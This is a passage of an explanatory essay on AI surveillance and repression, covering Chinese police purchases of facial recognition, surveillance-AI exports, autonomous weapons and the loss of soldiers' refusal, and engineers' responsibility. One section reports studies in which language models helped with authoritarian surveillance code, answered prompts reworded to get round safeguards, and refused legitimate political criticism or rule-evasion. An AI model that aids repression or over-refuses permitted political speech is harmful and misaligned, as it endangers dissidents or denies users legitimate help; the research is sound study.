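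The study compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time, while allowing for nationwide trends. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events), police contracts rose in the next quarter by 0.20 standard deviations, or about 0.7 contracts against a quarterly average of 1.7. Purchases barely rose before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras, and departments that had bought the AI hired fewer officers a year later.

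This pattern could still have another cause. A fast-growing city, for example, might have both more land disputes and a bigger police budget. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can affect whether people protest but has no obvious connection with police budgets. On a day of protests around the country, a thunderstorm might keep people in one city at home while people in a dry city march. The economists used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with one another and with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Police bought more AI after quarters with more predicted unrest, and the estimated effect, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, was nearly twice the earlier estimate.

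The method assumes that weather affects purchases only through unrest. A flood that emptied the local treasury would break this assumption, but controlling for local income and government revenue hardly changed the result. Weather alone, without the information about unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases.

There is good evidence that unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, but it is less clear that they always buy it to suppress dissent. Local governments in China spend more on digital surveillance after violent protests in particular, and the protesters' demands make little difference to how much they spend. Part of the motive may therefore be to keep public order, though cameras bought to identify rioters can also identify peaceful marchers.

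### Whether the technology reduced unrest

Police buy the most surveillance where they expect the most trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition look useless, or even harmful, when it worked. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether unrest-prone weather led to less unrest in places where police had already bought more AI. Their main estimate was

effect of unrest-prone weather = 0.918 − 0.227 × A,

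where A is the amount of AI that local police had bought by the previous quarter, in standard deviations above the average. In an average prefecture A is 0, so the effect is 0.918. Where A is 1, the effect falls to 0.691, which is about a quarter lower. It fell by more than half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the AI made no clear difference, which suggests that people fear being identified more than being filmed.

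The estimate has a standard error of 0.115, so the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about half. The results were somewhat stronger when the economists controlled for population.

Another possible explanation for the lower unrest is that competent local governments both buy more modern technology and settle grievances better. The economists checked this with a placebo test, which repeats an analysis with something that should have no effect. They used facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks. If competent administration were the explanation, those purchases should also have been associated with less unrest. The estimate was −0.044, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

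The placebo test supports the view that police use of the technology matters, but not decisively. The two estimates differ by 0.183. If they are independent, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.115² + 0.030²) ≈ 0.119, so the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the number of non-police contracts. The text gives 6,557, but the averages in the summary table imply about 18,700.

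Beraja and colleagues also checked whether earlier unrest or police hiring could explain the result, and neither did. Beraja told Dizikes (2023), in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, that the result "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest". This cautious wording seems right, because police did not buy the AI at random. A local government that bought it after a protest may also have jailed the organisers or pressured their families, and the data would not show this.

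The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Cheung (2024) interviewed about the book *The Sentinel State*, thinks Chinese authoritarianism depends less on facial recognition and GPS tracking than on people who spy. If Pei is right, police with a lot of AI may also have more informants, who would not appear in police hiring figures.

### From police contracts to commercial software

The study also followed the companies that sold the technology. A police contract counts as "politically motivated" if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. In the two years after its first such contract, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of about 49%. Around five of the ten were for commercial customers, such as shops. The companies had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. They also did better than companies that won contracts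 from non-police agencies in places with as much unrest.

Police contracts bring in money, and they can give a company access to large amounts of video for training its software. The company can then use what it has learned in other products. The contracts also roughly tripled the likelihood that a company would start exporting, but only about 1% of the companies with politically motivated contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021.

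Here the technology spread from the police to civilian customers, the opposite of what happened with San Diego's streetlights. But this didn't depend on repression, since police contracts in calm prefectures increased commercial software by nearly as much. The increase seems to come from government money and data, whatever the government's reason for buying.

Beraja and colleagues acknowledge limits to their findings. They infer a political motive from the timing, because no contract states one. Most of the new products were small advances. They studied only facial-recognition companies, so they could not tell whether the boom took talent or investment from other fields. They also do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, or that its success in AI comes mainly from repression. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) points out that repression,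 censorship and surveillance can also damage an economy's ability to innovate. A study of companies that won contracts would miss most of that damage.

### Exports of surveillance AI

The same four economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, studied the international trade. The 2025 version of their paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, lists 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. They started from the sources of a Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance, then searched company websites and news stories, and checked each deal by hand. Chinese companies made 250 of the deals and American companies made 215.

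For most of the analysis they used the hundred largest economies, of which 48 were strong democracies and 52 were weak democracies or autocracies.

| Average deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Chinese sellers | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| American sellers | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The average strong democracy made more than twice as many deals as the average country in the group of autocracies and weak democracies. According to the paper's abstract, autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI", but this is relative to their purchases of other advanced technology, such as robots. After controls for distance and the size of the economy, they are 3.8 percentage points less likely than strong democracies to buy a typical advanced technology from a given country, and about half a point less likely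 to buy surveillance AI. So they buy more surveillance AI than their low imports of other advanced technology would suggest, though most of the trade still goes to strong democracies.

Chinese exports of surveillance AI lean towards less democratic buyers. Compared with its sales of other advanced technology, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell it to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy. American exports had no such bias. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the difference. Neither did the self-imposed export bans at Microsoft, Google and IBM, since the pattern began before the first of these bans in 2018.

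Outside China, too, when unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, the chance of an AI deal with a Chinese supplier that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The economists found no such rise in strong democracies or in purchases from American companies. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from inside China because the lowest estimate is only marginally significant, the study has no equivalent of the weather test, and yearly data cannot show whether the protests or the purchase came first.

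The quality of elections declined more in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not think this shows that the technology caused the decline. A leader who wants more control may both buy cameras and harass the opposition. Purchases of American surveillance AI were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain, so the pattern does not seem specific to Chinese products. The study found no erosion of electoral institutions in strong democracies that bought from China.

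The paper also reports that 1 of 21 heavy importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers. If imports made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 11% of the time.

### What a count of deals leaves out

A deal shows that a company sold something, but not what the buyer did with it. A security system for one bridge and a face-recognition network for a capital each count as one deal. The economists knew the price of only about 5% of the deals. Some deals were between private companies, and others served ordinary law enforcement, such as one for Israeli software that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets.

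The list misses unannounced deals and excludes everything that governments buy at home, such as the 28,023 Chinese police contracts and the plate readers that American police buy from Flock. The higher number of imports in strong democracies therefore does not show that those countries watch their people more.

The election finding has a similar weakness. The index covers things like whether the opposition can run, whether the media are biased and whether the vote is peaceful. Police could identify everyone at a demonstration without changing any of these. The result is somewhat reassuring about democracies that buy Chinese equipment, but it does not rule out smaller-scale repression.

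### Political institutions or design

In the trade study, purchases of surveillance AI rose with unrest only in the less democratic countries. This suggests that political institutions affect how governments use the technology more than its design does. If design mattered more, similar abuses should appear under any government, rather than the same product doing more harm in an autocracy than in a democracy.

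Sania and colleagues emphasise design and operation in their June 2026 paper. They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to vary with the type of government. To test this, they traced six systems through ten stages, from the idea and purchase to testing, safeguards and current use. Their sources included audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative reports. They looked for features that helped with any of six authoritarian practices, such as weakening oversight or punishing people before they have done anything.

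Two of the six systems come from autocracies. Moscow's metro introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system, as a convenient way to pay. In 2022 police used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and arrested some former protesters shortly before public holidays. In Xinjiang, the police data platform combined sophisticated cameras with crude rules for deciding whom to detain.

The other four come from countries that democracy indexes rate as democracies:

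- Lavender, an Israeli military system, recommended people in Gaza as targets with a reported error rate of 10%. Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on a target, checking only that it was a man. The Israeli army says that analysts verify each target against international law.
- British police who use facial recognition vans have wide discretion, because Britain relies on a patchwork of recommendations instead of a dedicated law.
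- SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam developed to detect welfare fraud, wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often in tests.
- Flock also sells its plate readers to businesses and homeowners' associations, which generally face weaker oversight than the police.

The paper concluded that the type of government does not determine the risk, because features such as pooled data and weak rules appeared in both groups.

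That conclusion is only partly convincing, because many of these features are not technical. Russia's decision to exempt its security agencies from the limits on biometric data, for example, was political, and no engineer could have prevented it through design. The paper also covers only features that help authoritarian practices, and leaves those that counteract them for later research. Leaving out courts, elections and a free press makes democracies and autocracies look more alike than they are. Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck after audits found bias and tests showed that it did worse than the existing process. But it was the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled, and the British vans and Flock's network were still expanding at the time of the study.

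Of the six cases, Lavender is the hardest to reconcile with the view that institutions decide the outcome, because an elected government used it and it was the only one that led directly to deaths. But people in Gaza cannot vote in Israeli elections. Coyne and Hall's argument about foreign intervention applies here, since a country's institutions mostly protect its own citizens. Asking whom the institutions protect is therefore more useful than asking whether the country is a democracy.

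The design of the technology still matters. If Moscow's metro had accepted only cards and cash, the police could not have used its payment system to search for faces. On the present evidence, politics has more influence than design on whether a government represses people, while design has more influence on how quickly and cheaply it can do so.

### Whether surveillance replaces violence

Surveillance might at least make repression less brutal, since a government that can identify its opponents quietly may have less need to use violence against them. Daminov notes that autocrats increasingly use covert methods, such as censorship and surveillance, because these seem less expensive and less politically damaging than violence.

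Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, expects surveillance to increase repression instead. A dictator cannot easily tell committed opponents from mildly discontented people, because both hide their views. Arresting people indiscriminately provokes a backlash, so the regime keeps the mildly discontented quiet with public services, which everyone receives. Surveillance reveals who the committed opponents are, so the regime can jail them and spend less on keeping everyone else content.

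Xu tested this with the Golden Shield, a Chinese police project that plaintiffs in an American lawsuit accuse Cisco of helping to build. It began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes over the same period in those that did not. Local governments with the system spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and spent less on welfare and agriculture. Surveillance thus seems to have replaced benefits. The study did not measure beatings or killings.

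Evidence from other countries also counts against the idea that digital repression replaces violence. Wright, whose research linked digital repression to a lower risk of protest, found with two colleagues that dictatorships that increased digital repression also tended to torture and kill more opponents. The political scientist Anita Gohdes found that a larger share of the Syrian government's killings between 2013 and 2015 targeted particular individuals in places with good internet access, which makes people easier to monitor. These are correlations, and a frightened regime may increase every kind of repression at once.

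Egypt's government added surveillance to violent repression, though it is easy to think that one replaced the other. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) suggests that preventive repression and internet surveillance under President Sisi may help explain why Egypt had no protest movement like that of 2011 in the following decade. But in August 2013, weeks after the coup that Sisi led, security forces killed more than 800 people while clearing a sit-in. The government then jailed tens of thousands. Fear of more killings and arrests could have deterred protest even without surveillance.

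The answer also depends on what researchers count. Suppose police injure 100 people at each of ten protests a year. They then buy a system that lets them jail 200 organisers in advance, and only three protests take place. Injuries fall from 1,000 to 300, while political prisoners rise by 200. Researchers who counted only injuries would conclude that surveillance had replaced violence, while those who counted only prisoners would conclude that it had increased repression. Both conclusions would be correct, so a good test has to measure injuries, prisoners and the number of protests prevented.

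Surveillance can also silence people without any arrests. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) surveyed more than 500 students at two Chinese universities and found that both human and digital monitoring discouraged civic participation. Digital monitoring did less damage to the students' trust in one another and to the regime's legitimacy, probably because no human agent intruded on their lives. That makes it attractive to a government that wants people to obey without resenting it. In Kazakhstan, *Surveillance Silences the Informed* (Karpa) found that drawing attention to surveillance raised self-censorship by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The whole effect came from people who followed foreign media, so surveillance could silence many of those who know most about what their government leaves out of the news, even though the average effect is small.

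## How autonomous systems replace people who could refuse orders

Repression usually takes many people. Analysts identify opponents, police arrest them, and soldiers clear the streets when protests grow too large for the police. Any of these people might refuse, and a ruler who expects refusals may decide not to give the order. According to the refusal argument, obedient machines weaken this check. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from a research group that studies advanced AI, points out that even dictators now rely on others to keep power, and that AI systems loyal to one person could remove this constraint. Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, but people still have to carry out arrests and shootings almost everywhere.

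### How often soldiers refuse

In February 1986 President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines sent tanks and marines against unarmed crowds in Manila. Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017) describes how the officer in charge stalled by telling superiors that his troops were still getting into position. Marines took aim, broke into tears and retreated. Pilots refused to attack, and one said too many civilians would die. Marcos fell within days. In Serbia in 2000, police ignored radio orders to shoot at protesters marching on Belgrade.

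In August 2024, Bangladesh's generals decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the next day (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024, *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate*). That December, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament, but parliament voted within hours to end martial law. Several commanders had refused orders, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says they probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

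These cases are well known because the soldiers refused, so they can't show how common refusal is. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, provide a base rate. They looked for what they call a "dictator's endgame", in which a mostly peaceful mass movement demands that a ruler go, the police fail to contain it, and the ruler needs the army. They found 40 between 1946 and 2014:

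| What the armed forces did | Cases | Leader gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Refused or backed the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 of 5 with data |

Armies abandoned the ruler slightly more often than they defended him. Rulers survived the year in 7 of the 19 cases where the army used violence, and in only 2 of the other 21. The army's choice probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since generals are more likely to desert a ruler who is already losing.

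Croissant and colleagues also left out movements that had not yet met at least medium-scale repression, so in most of these cases many police had already obeyed orders. They counted the decision of the armed forces as an institution, which a few generals usually make. One general's refusal may achieve little. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army group near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the students in Tiananmen Square. The government replaced him, his soldiers went in under other officers, and the army killed hundreds of people.

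Ordinary soldiers can still influence their generals. A retired Bangladeshi brigadier told Paul and colleagues that "a lot of uneasiness within the troops" had probably put pressure on the army chief. A general commanding machines instead of troops would not face that pressure.

Pion-Berlin and colleagues found that soldiers disobey because of material grievances, closer ties to the public than to the government, dislike of policing work, illegal orders, and splits within the services. None of these would affect a machine unless somebody designed it to respond to them. Soldiers can also soften how they carry out an order without refusing it. According to Political Violence at Glance's *Military Dissent and Protest*, Latin American armies often deploy as ordered and then adjust their tactics to reduce the danger to protesters and themselves. This moderation may save more lives than open mutiny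 because it is more common, and machines that followed orders exactly would remove it too.

But rulers can already get round a reluctant army by recruiting elite guards, hiring foreigners or bringing in troops from distant provinces. In Sudan in June 2019, two months after the army had removed the president, a separate paramilitary force killed more than 100 people at a protest camp. In January 2026, Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters, mainly with ordinary firearms. The government's own count was more than 3,000 people killed. Machines would therefore add most to the power of a ruler who cannot find or afford enough loyal gunmen.

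### Roff's argument

The political scientist Heather Roff applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons in a 2016 essay for the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, when most of the debate about them concerned war. She expected the weapons to spread to countries that could not develop them, and argued that authoritarian governments would have strong incentives to buy them for use at home rather than against other states.

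Her argument builds on a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that every leader depends on a "winning coalition", the group whose support keeps the leader in office, and has to reward its members with money, status or public goods. In a dictatorship this group includes the people who run the police and the army. If weapons linked to surveillance systems could find and attack opponents without those people, the leader could stop rewarding them and use the weapons to intimidate them too.

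Roff answers two objections. The first is that rulers need large bureaucracies, which machines cannot replace. She accepts that this has always been true, but argues that every past system of terror relied on corruptible and fickle people, so history may be a poor guide to a system that does not rely on people. The second is that people eventually rise up against constant terror. She concedes that they may, but thinks a leader with oil money or foreign aid might survive anyway, and that one success would lead others to try the same.

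Her first reply covers only violence. A ruler also needs people to collect taxes, run power stations and grow food, and those people can strike. Free resources matter so much to her argument because a government funded by oil revenue needs fewer willing workers than one funded by income tax.

A reader's comment under the essay describes a more plausible near-term version, in which riot-control robots still need remote human operators. These operators would be fewer than today's riot police and would work in a few buildings, and the government could check their digital records. A few armed loyalists could then control many unarmed operators. Research from Harvard's Belfer Center on the 2011 Arab uprisings supports this, as it found that subordinates were most likely to obey commanders who could monitor them closely and punish them.

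### A worked example

Suppose that a crackdown needs at least 7 of 10 units to obey, and that each unit decides independently and obeys with probability 0.6. The probability that exactly k units obey is C(10, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from 10. Adding the results for 7, 8, 9 and 10 gives

0.215 + 0.121 + 0.040 + 0.006 ≈ 0.382.

The crackdown succeeds about 38% of the time. Now replace five of the units with machines that always obey. Only 2 of the remaining 5 human units have to obey, and the crackdown fails only if none or one of them does:

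1 − 0.4^5 − 5 × 0.6 × 0.4^4 = 1 − 0.010 − 0.077 ≈ 0.913.

Success rises to about 91%, although the human units are exactly as reluctant as before.

| Units replaced by machines | Human units that must obey | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 10 | 38% |
| 1 | 6 of 9 | 48% |
| 3 | 4 of 7 | 71% |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | 91% |
| 7 | 0 of 3 | 100% |

A ruler can therefore gain a lot long before the army is fully automated. In this model, rulers whose soldiers are wavering gain the most. If each unit obeys with probability 0.9, the chance of success is about 99% without any machines, so five machine units add almost nothing. If each obeys with probability 0.2, five machine units raise the chance of success from about 0.1% to 26%.

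### Refusals that spread and machines that fail

In real units, soldiers influence one another's decisions about whether to obey. An essay reposted by Brewminate describes how an officer who learns that others share the same doubts starts to wonder whether they will obey, and then considers disobeying too. In Sudan, scattered protests continued for more than three months without large defections. When the protesters gathered outside military headquarters in April 2019, soldiers wavered and then protected them from loyalist militias. The army removed the president within a week.

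In the extreme case, either all the human units obey, with probability 0.6, or all refuse. The chance of success is then 60% with either no machine units or five, because five cannot do the job alone, but 100% with seven. In a less extreme case, the army is equally likely to be loyal, with each human unit obeying with probability 0.9, or rebellious, with each obeying with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.6, and five machine units raise the chance of success from about 50% to 74%. So machines still help when refusals spread, but less than in the simple example, unless there are enough of them to act alone.

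Machines also need operators, mechanics, fuel and a working network. Suppose all five machine units depend on one control centre, and q is the probability that the centre works and its staff obey. If it breaks down or they refuse, the five human units fall short of the seven units needed, so the chance of success is q × 0.913, or 73% at q = 0.8. The ruler is more likely to succeed with this mixed force than with ten human units if q is above about 0.42.

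A shared control centre gives opponents of an autonomous force a single target. One technician with the right password could stop half the force, which no single soldier could do, and a foreign government might break in. Rulers can respond by giving the few remaining jobs to relatives and loyalists. The check on the ruler then depends on a much smaller group, chosen for their obedience.

### Armed drones inside national borders

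There is no record of a government using a fully autonomous force against its own people. The nearest comparison is armed drones, nearly all of which had a remote human pilot.

| Country | Armed system | Who decided to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, since 2016 | Bayraktar TB2 drones | Remote crew |
| Ethiopia, since 2021 | Turkish, Chinese and Iranian drones | Remote crew |
| Nigeria, 2023 | Army drones | Remote crew |
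| Myanmar, since the 2021 coup | Crewed aircraft, and increasingly drones | Pilots on board or remote |
| Haiti, since 2025 | Small drones carrying explosives | Remote pilot |
| Libya, 2020 | Kargu-2 | Unclear |

Ethiopia used its drones against rebels in the Tigray region and later in Amhara. A January 2022 strike on a camp for displaced people in Dedebit, Tigray, killed at least 57 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch. Nigeria's army, which was hunting armed gangs, killed at least 85 people at a religious gathering in December 2023 and called it a mistake. The campaign group Drone Wars UK counted at least 943 civilian deaths in 50 drone strikes across six African countries between November 2021 and November 2024.

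Several governments have used armed drones at home, with terrible results for civilians. They have used them mostly in civil wars and against armed groups rather than against demonstrators. Haiti's strikes are the closest to policing, because a government task force aims them at criminal gangs in the capital. One strike in September 2025 killed at least eight children. It may well have been unlawful, but the government was not trying to punish dissent.

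There is also little sign that these governments bought drones because their pilots refused to fly. Drones are cheaper than jets, can stay in the air for hours, and put no pilot at risk. Where governments had crewed aircraft, the crews often obeyed orders. In 2011 Turkish jets bombed Kurdish villagers who were smuggling fuel across the Iraqi border, killing 34. In April 2023 Myanmar's air force attacked a gathering in the village of Pazigyi with a jet and a helicopter, killing more than 160 people. Myanmar's resistance widely used small armed drones before the army did, so the technology at first helped the rebels more than the government.

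Libya is the only case in the table that may have involved an autonomous attack. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces allied to the government had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made loitering munition (a small drone that circles, finds a target and crashes into it), against retreating fighters. They did not establish whether it had selected any targets without an operator. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) notes that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used such autonomous modes in combat. It adds that "human-in-the-loop" can now mean a person who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why.

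States use drones on a far larger scale against each other. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, mostly small ones for use against the Russian army, and drones now cause most of the casualties on both sides. Pilots fly most of them, but some can steer themselves for the last part of the flight if jamming cuts the radio link. Russia, an authoritarian state, has used its armed drones overwhelmingly in a foreign war. Roff's emphasis on domestic use looks wrong so far if we count weapons, but it holds up better if we count governments, because Ethiopia, Nigeria, Mali and Burkina Faso have all used armed drones mainly inside their own borders.

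The war could still make her prediction more likely to come true. Jamming gives armies, but not police facing unarmed crowds, a strong reason to develop weapons that work without an operator. Once those weapons exist, a ruler who distrusts human operators could buy the weapons cheaply through the equipment channel that Coyne and Hall describe.

Remote control may weaken the check even without autonomy, because distance makes obedience easier. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s, about 65% of volunteers obeyed orders to give what they believed were severe electric shocks to a person in another room. When the person was in the same room, 40% obeyed. The volunteers were not soldiers, and critics doubt that all of them believed the shocks were real. But if units in the worked example obeyed at those two rates, the crackdown would succeed about 5% of the time at close range and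 51% at a distance. The marines in Manila could see the people they were supposed to shoot directly in front of them. Russian drone pilots in the Ukrainian region of Kherson saw their victims on a screen, and a UN commission found in 2025 that the pilots had deliberately attacked civilians over many months.

### Armed police robots

Police have used robots to apply force in only a handful of known cases. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas, Texas, killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. Police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and killed him. Officers made every decision, so the robot protected them but did not replace anyone who could have refused an order.

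In November 2022 San Francisco's governing board voted 8–3 to let police use remotely controlled robots to kill in extreme emergencies. It reversed the decision a week later after a public outcry. Some robot makers also forbid customers to arm their products.

Israel's use of robotic force is closer to crowd control. In 2022 its army installed remotely controlled turrets in the West Bank, including one over a checkpoint in Hebron. They can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps track the target, and a soldier decides when to fire. The people below are mostly Palestinians under military occupation who, unlike San Francisco's residents, cannot vote out the officials responsible.

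These few cases do not show that police robots lead to repression. They are also a weak test of the refusal argument, because a human controlled each robot and none faced a large crowd. According to the comment on Roff's essay, remotely operated riot control might even save lives, because operators who are in no danger have less reason to shoot. But it could also make protests easier to suppress, according to the same comment, because a crackdown with fewer deaths produces fewer martyrs.

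### Analysts and language models

A government has to identify its opponents before it can arrest them, and this used to take a huge staff. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people full-time in 1989, in a country of 16 million. Intelligence analysts, like soldiers, can refuse orders. In 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, publicly refused to take part in surveillance of Palestinians in the occupied territories.

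Analysts can also leak, and one person can expose a secret programme, whereas stopping the crackdown in the example above required four of the ten units to refuse. If 10,000 analysts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. If software does most of the reading and only 100 analysts remain, the chance falls to about 1%. Replacing analysts, which requires no robots, might therefore weaken public oversight sooner than replacing soldiers would.

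Language models could take over some of this work, so it matters whether they refuse. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. Claude and ChatGPT resisted all the direct requests and Gemini resisted most. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. In the hardest version, the request was a routine programming task, and only the surrounding code revealed the authoritarian purpose. All five models complied with these requests almost every time. One fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. In one of the very rare refusals, Claude declined to improve code for identifying and disrupting dissidents.

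An AI model that sees only the files for one task has much less chance to become suspicious than a human programmer, who works in an office, hears what the system is for, and can learn more about it over months. A human given only a bug report with no explanation might not do much better than the model.

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) put 110 surveillance-related requests to the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. Half were in plain language and half were worded to get round its safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 73 of the 110, including 33 of the 55 plain requests. Some answers began with a refusal but still provided useful material.

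These figures do not show that ChatGPT helps with two thirds of all repressive requests, because Hussain chose the prompts to explore a range of possible outputs, one person rated the answers, and some requests were ordinary technical tasks with many legitimate uses. Much of the information was probably available elsewhere. Hussain thinks the main danger is that a chatbot gathers scattered material and adapts it to the user's needs, which would help a poorly equipped government more than one that already employs good engineers. The study did not compare ChatGPT with a web search, so it is unknown how much more ChatGPT would help.

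Companies can notice misuse that their models miss. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding discussion of human rights protests on social media. The company's staff refused to serve these users after the model had helped them. A government can avoid this check by running an open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download, on its own computers.

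Developers can also train models to refuse more often. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reports that Anthropic now uses the Dictatorship Eval to train and test its models, and that the models' scores have improved. Hall welcomes this but wants secret test scenarios, since a model can do well on questions it has already practised. Hall warns that a powerful official or the head of an AI company will always be able to get round a model's guardrails.

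### Whether machines could restrain abuse

Some lawyers hope machines could be a stronger check than people. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes that AI agents, especially those doing government work, should be designed to refuse illegal orders. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so serves their principal and they can get away with it. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether a future military robot should refuse a manifestly unlawful order.

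If the five machine units in the worked example always refused an unlawful crackdown, the ruler could never get the seven units needed, and the chance of success would fall from 38% to zero. The same machines could make the crackdown nearly certain or impossible, depending on who controls their instructions.

The case for designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders is strongest where the threat of punishment now restrains officials. Lawfare, an American law and security publication, notes that soldiers who obey a criminal order can go to prison, which is a powerful check on a president, but that nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent. *Law-Following AI* therefore suggests that a government agency should have to show that an AI agent follows the law before deploying it. A democracy with independent courts could enforce such a rule, but a dictator would buy or train agents that do not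 refuse.

Even a machine that obeyed the law perfectly would protect people only from abuses that the law forbids. Ghiotto (2025), who regards the American military as the final check on a president who turns to crime, notes that this check works only if the orders are unlawful. Georgia's fines on protesters for standing in the road were legal, so a law-following machine would have issued them faster than the police did. Existing models may have a related weakness, since their refusals can protect repressive governments as well as obstruct them. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help people evade rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a July 2026 test of ten commercial models by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions,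 found that the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning restrictive countries and 14% for permissive ones.

Machines could also keep exact records of every order and action, which might deter commanders who fear a later trial. But that would require somebody to preserve the records and let outsiders see them. *Law-Following AI* notes that AI henchmen could have erasable memory, and Forethought reports that government AI contracts often require the supplier to retain no data. Recording may also fail to change behavior. In Washington, D.C., researchers randomly assigned body cameras to more than 2,000 police officers and found no detectable effect on the use of force.

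Heller (2023), a legal scholar, argues that critics of autonomous weapons tend to compare them with an ideal soldier who sees clearly and stays calm, while real soldiers suffer from fear, anger, bias and exhaustion. He concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than people do. His claim is about war, but it has some force when governments use soldiers against their own citizens. On Bloody Sunday in 1972, British paratroopers shot dead 13 people at a civil rights march in Northern Ireland. A public inquiry later found that soldiers had lost their self-control and fired without justification, which a machine with strict rules might not have done.

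The killings in Tiananmen Square were different because the government had ordered the army to clear the square. Calmer troops might have carried out that order more efficiently. In Manila, the marines held their fire partly because they were distressed. Removing emotion should therefore help most against violence that nobody ordered, and could make violence worse when a ruler has ordered it.

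## Moral responsibility for intended and foreseeable uses

Unlike the marines in Manila, engineers usually have to decide years before any harm happens whether to take part, and most of what they build may be useful. Suppose a city hires a company to count vehicles at its junctions. An engineer there writes the software that turns video into counts, and the system keeps the video for five days so that technicians can check the counts. Two years later, police search the stored video for people at a peaceful march and arrest the organisers. The engineer only wanted to improve traffic, so it is hard to say how much she should answer for the search and the arrests.

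### Three distinctions

A direct effect of a technology is what it does in the use its makers designed it for, without a later decision by someone else. For example, surveillance cameras directly film everyone who walks past. Arrests made using the footage are an indirect effect, because police had to obtain the video and choose whom to look for.

An engineer intends the effects she is trying to achieve, and may foresee others. To tell them apart, the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), suggests asking whether the plan would still succeed if the effect never happened. The counts would be just as accurate if police made no arrests, so the engineer does not intend the arrests, even if she expects them.

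A scientist may also fail to expect an effect that she should have expected. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas calls scientists negligent if they never think about plausible unintended effects, and reckless if they recognise those effects and do nothing.

| Effect of the traffic system | Does someone else have to decide? | The engineer's state of mind |
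|---|---|---|
| Shorter queues | No | Intended |
| Video of every passer-by | No | Foreseen but not intended |
| Police find a hit-and-run driver | Yes | Foreseen, perhaps welcome |
| Police identify peaceful marchers | Yes | Foreseen, or carelessly missed |

An indirect effect can be intended, as when an engineer adds a face search because she wants police to find protesters. "The police did it" and "we never meant it" are therefore separate defences, and neither shows that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

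### The narrow view and double effect

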